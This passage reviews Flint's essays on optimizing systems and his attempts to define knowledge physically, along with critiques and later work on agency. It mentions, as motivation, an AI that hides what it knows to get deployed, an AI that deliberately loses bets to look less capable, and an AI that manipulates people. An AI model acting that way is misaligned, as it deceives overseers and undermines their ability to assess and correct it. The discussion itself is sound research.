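The second premise is mostly right, since all three examples can keep moving toward the same kind of outcome from many starting points and despite some interference. Flint could reply that they are less retargetable than AI, because no known small change would redirect a vacuum bubble toward a different outcome, but he would mostly be conceding Kosoy's point, because retargetability is a way of comparing optimizing systems and not part of the definition.

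The third premise is harder to separate from Flint's account than it looks. Consider a door that opens with one of 1,000 codes. A machine that always enters 417 only works if that happens to be the code. Another machine tries each code in turn and remembers the one that works. If we count the door's code as part of the starting state, the second machine works from 1,000 times as many starting states. Learning therefore shows up in Flint's framework as a particular kind of broad basin. (Kosoy sets aside the problem of traps, which would arise here if the lock jammed for good after three wrong codes.)

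Kosoy has identified a kind of breadth that matters a lot for AI, but Flint's measure of robustness doesn't distinguish it from other kinds. A ball can roll to the bottom of a very wide valley without coping with any uncertainty about what kind of world it is in.

Learning isn't a perfectly clean boundary either. Influenza viruses keep evolving around people's immunity, so over the years the viral population adapts to conditions it hasn't met before, though no single virus learns anything. Ruling this out as learning would require a more precise definition than the review gives.

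The conclusion also goes further than the premises. They show that "optimizing system" is too broad to mark out AI risk, but a broad concept can still be a useful starting point if we then add learning. Kosoy would presumably reply that adding learning is the hard part. Kosoy argues in the review that the whole difficulty of embedded agency may be how to define learning without an unphysical split between agent and world, and reports having recently addressed this problem without much help from the concept of optimizing systems. This work is probably infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an agent that is itself part of the physical world can learn about that world, which is the subject of an interview in Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

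### Later work on agency

In January 2025, Wentworth described a broad notion of "basic agency" in an account of the alignment problem that links to Flint's essay. A basic agent acts differently in different conditions, so that its surroundings consistently end up looking optimized for the same goal. Thermostats, *E. coli* and organisms generally count, which presumably includes trees. The definition resembles Flint's broad basin and small target set, but it also requires that describing the system as pursuing a goal compress our description of it. Wentworth also separates the agent from its environment, and lists how to draw the boundary as an open question.

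In *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, Alfred Harwood (2025) uses optimization to explain a gap in a theorem from control theory. The theorem concerns controllers that keep a system in a set of good states, and it implies that the controller's states must match those of its environment one to one. Harwood hoped to turn it into a proof that optimizers contain models of the world. But the theorem assumes that the system is already in a good state and stays there. In Flint's terms, it covers only the target set and not the rest of the basin, from which an optimizer moves the system toward the target.

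Harwood gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Each matches the other, so each counts as a model of the other, but breaking one does not affect the other. Harwood mentions Flint only in a footnote, which lists Flint's definition among three ways of describing optimization. The criticism applies to all three.

Mateusz Bagiński's *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (2026) considers things that achieve goals only by using machinery that isn't their own, much as viruses need a host cell's machinery to reproduce. A goal in a human mind might be similar, since it does nothing until the mind starts planning for it. Bagiński isn't sure that such a thing should be called an agent, and suggests "(scaffolded) optimizer" as a less committal term for an entity that achieves a goal despite obstacles within some "tolerance region". The tolerance region is related to Flint's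 idea of robustness, but Bagiński applies it to a single entity. Flint would more likely say that the virus and the cell together are the optimizing system.

Steven Byrnes (2026) tests most directly whether the idea helps with alignment, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He wants to distinguish an AI that gives people good counsel from one that manipulates them, which is difficult because even true information can change what people want. One proposal is for the AI to provide relevant information without optimizing for what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes cites Flint's essay for a definition of optimization broad enough to state this proposal. In Flint's terms, we could ask whether the AI and the person together keep returning to the same desire when something pushes the person away from it.

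Byrnes thinks the proposal fits our intuitions about manipulation well, but rejects it. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to work out true and surprising things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. An AI that is good at this has to notice when someone is confused and keep trying new explanations until they understand. That is also optimization aimed at a person's mind, and beliefs are too entangled with desires for the AI to affect only the beliefs. A patient teacher and a skilled manipulator would both pass Flint's test for an optimizing system, and ruling out both would make the AI useless for that work.

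## Four attempts to define knowledge in physical terms

Kosoy's 2022 objection that agents need to learn is closely related to a question Flint had already studied. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it would mean, physically, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. His usual example is a shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, where someone points to a corner and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint wanted a definition that would let us test this claim from the physical facts alone, without knowing in advance which parts of the container are computers or agents. Over six posts he tried four definitions and rejected all of them.

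### What the definition was for

The first post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), gives practical reasons for defining knowledge in physical terms. Developers produce machine learning systems through large-scale search and often don't understand how they work internally. A robot vacuum might unexpectedly learn a lot about the people it lives with. If we could recognize knowledge in a physical system, we might notice this before selling the vacuum, switch it off later, or limit how much it learns to limit its power.

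Asking the machine what it knows may not work. Flint was particularly worried about a system that realizes it is being trained and then gives whatever answers will convince its overseers to deploy it. Such a system must first learn about the training process, but it could hide this knowledge. Flint therefore wanted a definition of knowledge based on the system's mechanism rather than its answers.

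Flint wanted the definition to give necessary and sufficient conditions, so that anything that steers the future towards a goal has to accumulate knowledge in the defined sense. It should apply to any region of space without assuming how the matter in or around it is organized. It could define "agent" or "computer" along the way but not take them as basic, and it did not have to provide a practical way to detect knowledge.

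Flint also had a theoretical reason. A ball rolling into a valley, a computer finding √2 and a crew building a house are all optimizing systems, but Flint thought that only the crew accumulates knowledge. He hypothesized that accumulating knowledge may be what distinguishes systems that optimize because they contain an agent. This is close to Kosoy's view, but Flint hoped to reach it without first dividing the world into an agent and its environment.

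### Resemblance

Flint's first definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region looks more and more like the whole system. This works for a sailing ship's chart, whose lines gradually come to match the coast. For pictures, Flint suggests pairing each point on the map with the matching point on the ground and checking whether the brightness of one helps predict the brightness of the other.

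It fails for a map in computer memory. Suppose an object in the container can be in any of eight places, numbered 0 to 7. A computer finds it with a camera and writes the number into three memory cells. If the object is in place 5, the cells hold 101. The cells don't look like an object in place 5, and under a different numbering 101 would mean a different place. We can't work out the numbering from a single snapshot of the container.

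The commenter Chris Leong thought this problem was general, because a collection of particles represents something only under some interpretation. Leong also doubted that knowledge has a neat definition independent of goals. Flint agreed that knowledge is relative to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artifact that explains the deep structure of the universe to any intelligent species that finds it.

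Leong suggested a score combining the complexity of the decoder with how much the decoded message helps to predict. Flint replied that a random string is also complex, and asked why the laws of physics give their reader power when the random string doesn't. Leong's score also counted predictions, which a random string wouldn't help with, so Flint's objection is a good one only against using complexity alone.

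### Mutual information

We can discover the computer's numbering by running the container many times with the object in different places. This leads to Flint's second definition, that knowledge accumulates when the mutual information between a region and the rest of the system increases:

mutual information = entropy of A + entropy of B − entropy of A and B together

Entropy here is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions we need to identify a state. If all eight places are equally likely, the object's position has 3 bits of entropy. Before the scan, the memory cells always hold 000, so they have no entropy, and the mutual information is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 bits. After the scan, it is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits, regardless of how the computer numbers the places.

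But light from the object also hits the computer's casing, where it excites electrons and breaks chemical bonds. If the casing has entropy C and these marks are enough to identify the object's position, then the joint entropy of the casing and the position is also C. Their mutual information is therefore 3 + C − C = 3 bits, the same as for the computer's memory. Similarly, a rock orbiting the Earth picks up enormous amounts of information about human affairs from the light that reaches it.

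One reader doubted that the casing carries this information, because we don't know what else has affected the marks. In the extreme case, a separate hidden coin toss decides whether to flip each position bit, and the marks then carry no information for anyone who hasn't seen the tosses. Ordinary noise doesn't erase all of the information. If each mark agreed with a particular position bit only 51% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of 100,000 such marks would still be wrong less than once in a billion tries.

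Other readers suggested looking at how easily the information disappears. If we measure the casing less precisely, we lose the marks, but we can still read 101 from the memory cells. If we move a rock by a couple of atoms, it picks up different information about human history, while a ship moved by the same distance draws the same chart. This seems like a real difference between the cases, although the reader who proposed it noted that someone can know where a single atom is.

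Mutual information is also a problem for Flint's hypothesis about agents. A valley's lowest point might be in any of eight places. Once a ball has settled, its position identifies the lowest point. Its mutual information with the valley has then risen by 3 bits, so by this measure the ball accumulates knowledge too.

A commenter called duck_master kept the definition and accepted that a rock has knowledge under it, arguing that what knowledge an object has depends on how finely we describe it. A description of a rock's quantum state would contain information about human affairs, while an ordinary description would mostly cover what the rock is made of and where it has cracked. Flint replied that he was looking for something both informative and ready for action. He would be less concerned about a vacuum that had only recorded videos of people than about one that understood their psychology.

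duck_master then proposed that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on. Flint thought simplicity couldn't be the whole answer. Notches in a piece of wood that record the moon's path are very simple, but a textbook on Newtonian mechanics is much more useful, even as a PDF. duck_master had also suggested measuring some kinds of knowledge through bets. Flint agreed that this works if the system is honest, but a deceptive AI might lose money on purpose to look less intelligent.

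Another reader wanted to start with very basic definitions and build up from them. Mutual information would count as knowledge, even in a rock. A second kind, know-how, would be the ability to take part successfully in a pattern, as a screw does when it fits a threaded hole. Information would be accessible for a goal if it made the object better at achieving that goal. This would distinguish the computer's memory cells from its casing, because only the cells help the computer do anything.

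Flint liked the screw example but asked how to define a goal. One candidate is the target set of an optimizing system, from his 2020 essay, though this would bring back the problem of who chooses the set.

### Digital abstraction layers

Flint's third definition counts only information held in a digital abstraction layer, which is a way of grouping a system's detailed states so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next group. A memory cell's electrons can be arranged in a huge number of ways, but to predict what a program will do we only need to know whether each cell is "high" or "low". Similarly, each position in DNA holds one of four bases, or 2 bits, however its atoms are moving.

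The clearest example is a large pattern in Conway's Game of Life that runs a second Game of Life, in which each large "cell" is made of many thousands of ordinary ones. If we group boards by which large cells are on, we can use the usual rules to predict which large cells will be on next, without tracking the small ones.

Most groupings don't work like this. Flint's example is grouping boards by whether each row has an even or odd number of live cells. An empty board is even in every row and stays that way. A board whose only live cells are four in one row, three side by side and the fourth far away, is also even in every row, so it starts in the same group. One step later the lone cell has died and the other three have become a vertical line, so three rows are odd and the two boards are in different groups.

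This definition is meant to include computer memory, genes and brains but exclude the marks on the casing. As Flint words it, however, it uses the mutual information between the layer and the detailed state of the whole system, which includes the layer itself. If a computer fills three blank memory cells with random bits, the mutual information rises from 0 to 3 bits because the system's state determines what the cells contain, even though the computer has learned nothing.

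We could fix this by comparing the layer only with everything outside it. Flint wanted to allow for self-knowledge, as when a computer uses an electron microscope to map its own processor. The fix can handle this case if we treat the memory as the region and the processor as part of the memory's surroundings.

Flint rejected the definition for another reason. A computer that records everything its camera sees has at least as much information about its surroundings as one that turns the same images into a useful model, because processing the images can't add information about the world that wasn't in them and usually discards some. The recording computer also has more information than a person who understands what happened but can't recall the details. Flint worries about a vacuum that replaces a year of video with a good model of its owners' psychology, but under this definition that vacuum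 would have lost knowledge.

The same problem arises in arithmetic. duck_master didn't know what 384,384 × 20,201 was until a calculator gave the answer, 7,764,941,184. The calculation clearly added knowledge but no information, because the two factors already determined the answer.

### Counting the effort

Some readers tried to measure how hard it is to get at the information. Chloe Thompson, who was building on Leong's suggestion, proposed that the knowledge a region r contains about a fact x is:

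K(x) − K(x | r)

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and K(x | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given r. If a map makes it much easier to write a program that outputs a treasure's location, the map contains a lot of knowledge about it.

Thompson soon withdrew the proposal, having confused the length of a program with its running time. Suppose x is a pair of random 1,000-digit prime numbers and r is their product. Writing down the primes takes about 6,600 bits. Given the product, a very short program can find them by trying every possible divisor, so the measure gives the product a nearly perfect score. But that program would need about 10⁹⁹⁹ attempts or more. Thompson also found that the average version of the measure is close to ordinary mutual information, which Flint had already rejected.

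Lorenzo, another commenter, proposed measuring a region's knowledge of something by counting the yes-or-no questions about it that an observer could answer by examining the region. The observer would have no previous exposure to the thing and could spend only a limited amount of effort. A rock would then contain little knowledge, because it's hard to decode. Flint thought the limit on effort was "really spot on". He compared a chemistry textbook, the journal papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the laboratory equipment. An observer could answer more questions from each of these than from the one before, but it would take more work.

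Flint pointed out that the questions also need to be weighted by importance, since someone trying to make a molecule cares more about which reactions to use than about how heavy a particular flask is. Another reader described knowledge as a sort of crystallized computation, which would explain why a textbook is worth more than the data it is based on.

This seems the most promising of the suggested repairs, but it doesn't meet Flint's requirements yet. Someone still has to define effort and say which questions matter. The proposal also starts with an observer, but Flint wanted to avoid taking agents as basic.

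### Precipitation of action

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) proposes a fourth definition, in which knowledge accumulates when an entity's actions become more finely tuned to a particular configuration of its environment.

In one example, a computer searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first it has a good chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is. As observations come in, it commits to one position. Just before it transmits, it will almost certainly succeed if the satellite is there and fail if someone has secretly moved it. Flint found this loss of flexibility counterintuitive, because we usually think knowledge makes us more flexible. Similarly, someone who learns to use a search engine does better in the actual world but worse in possible worlds where search engines give false answers.

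Flint turns this into a test. An agent runs in one environment for a while and is then "kidnapped" into another. The test compares how it does there with how it would have done if it had started there. If it does systematically worse across many similar environments, it had accumulated knowledge about the first environment.

Suppose a go-kart uses a camera to plan its turns, and takes 10 seconds to get round a left turn it has seen coming. If we replace a right turn with a left one at the last moment, the kart takes 13 seconds. The 3-second difference is a sign of knowledge. A simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall might take 20 seconds either way, so it has none. Adding a data recorder to the simpler kart doesn't change how it drives, so the test avoids the counterexample to the third definition.

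Some things that aren't knowledge also pass the test. If a sharp curb on the first course punctures a kart's tire, the kart will do worse on the second course than if it had started there. We could exclude this case by also requiring that time spent in an environment make the agent better at handling it. But the ball in the valley would still pass, so the test wouldn't distinguish it from Flint's builders. If the ball has settled at the lowest point and we swap in a valley with a different lowest point, it has to roll again, whereas it would already be at the bottom if it had started in the new valley.

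In Flint's own counterexample, a ship's crew makes an accurate chart of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action ever depends on the chart, so the definition implies that no knowledge accumulated. But someone who boarded the ship could have watched the crew draw the chart.

A commenter called Pattern didn't see much of a problem, since the ship acquired information and then lost it. Flint replied that he would like to be able to say that, but under the definition the ship never had any knowledge to lose. The same issue matters for the vacuum, because if it is building a model of human psychology, Flint wants to know before it acts on the model, and even if it never does.

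The natural fix, which one reader suggested, is to ask what would have happened if the ship had survived. Another reader expected Flint to object that it's unclear how to define such alternatives using only a physical system and a region inside it. But the kidnapping test already relies on imagined alternatives. The harder problem is deciding which ones to allow. If we can imagine someone rescuing the chart, we can also imagine a superintelligence finding the orbiting rock and reading human history from it.

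Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argued that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to the agents around them. To make this precise, we would have to model the surroundings and see who might read the map. His account explains the intuition well, but it again makes knowledge depend on agents.

Flint treats knowledge as something that shows up in an agent's actions. John Wentworth offered a model from economics in which ignorance limits the actions an agent can choose. The agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, but must choose the same action in states it can't tell apart.

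Wentworth's example is a medieval smith whose iron varies in composition. Suppose there are two equally common kinds, and the smith can treat a batch in two ways:

| Treatment | Plows from soft iron | Plows from hard iron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 8 |

A smith who can't tell the kinds apart should always use A, which gives 6 plows per batch on average. If someone labels the iron, the smith can use A on soft iron and B on hard iron, for an average of 9, so the label is worth 3 plows per batch. The label also widens the smith's options before the smith uses it, so the model can account for an unused chart. But the model takes an agent and its choices as given.

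### Philosophy and the correspondence view

The sequence ends with a literature review, published on July 10, 2021. Flint first considers probability theory, which can be used to build a machine that updates its beliefs on evidence. He doesn't think it helps much with recognizing knowledge in a machine someone else has built, just as assembly instructions for one computer don't explain what computation is. He also credits Yudkowsky's essay *Engines of Cognition* with showing that thermodynamics rules out gaining knowledge without physical evidence. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

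He then turns to philosophy, relying mainly on an encyclopedia article. Much of the modern debate starts from the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. The standard counterexamples, called Gettier cases, involve beliefs that are justified but true only by luck. For example, someone might read the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right at that moment. Philosophers have proposed extra conditions, such as a causal connection between the fact and the belief, but other philosophers have found counterexamples to those.

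Flint found this literature "extremely disappointing". He thought philosophers paid too much attention to the meaning of the word "knowledge" and always started with a subject who has beliefs. He is right that this doesn't tell us how to inspect a neural network. But he may have dismissed the literature too quickly. Some philosophers have proposed that a belief must be sensitive to the actual state of the world to count as knowledge, which is close to the idea behind his fourth definition. And the philosopher Fred Dretske had already based an account of knowledge on information theory in 1981.

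The next day Flint published a more despairing post, *The inescapability of knowledge* (2021), in which he argues that knowledge can't consist of a correspondence between map and territory, because such correspondences are "common as pig tracks". He rejects several solutions. Knowledge can't require the ability to make predictions, since a chemistry textbook makes none by itself. Adding a decoder doesn't help if a superintelligence could work out chemistry from an ordinary rock. Making knowledge relative to a reader seems to deny that an accurate history of a battle is objectively different from a careless one. Defining knowledge as whatever helps us achieve our goals only restates the question.

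These arguments show that correspondence alone isn't enough, but they don't rule out a definition that also counts the work needed to use the correspondence. A superintelligence might learn chemistry from a rock, but it would have to do far more work than a student with a textbook. Flint had welcomed this kind of distinction in his reply to Lorenzo. He still thought there was more to say about knowledge as a physical phenomenon, and suggested that in humans it seems to involve organizing and compressing evidence into a form useful for planning towards many different goals.
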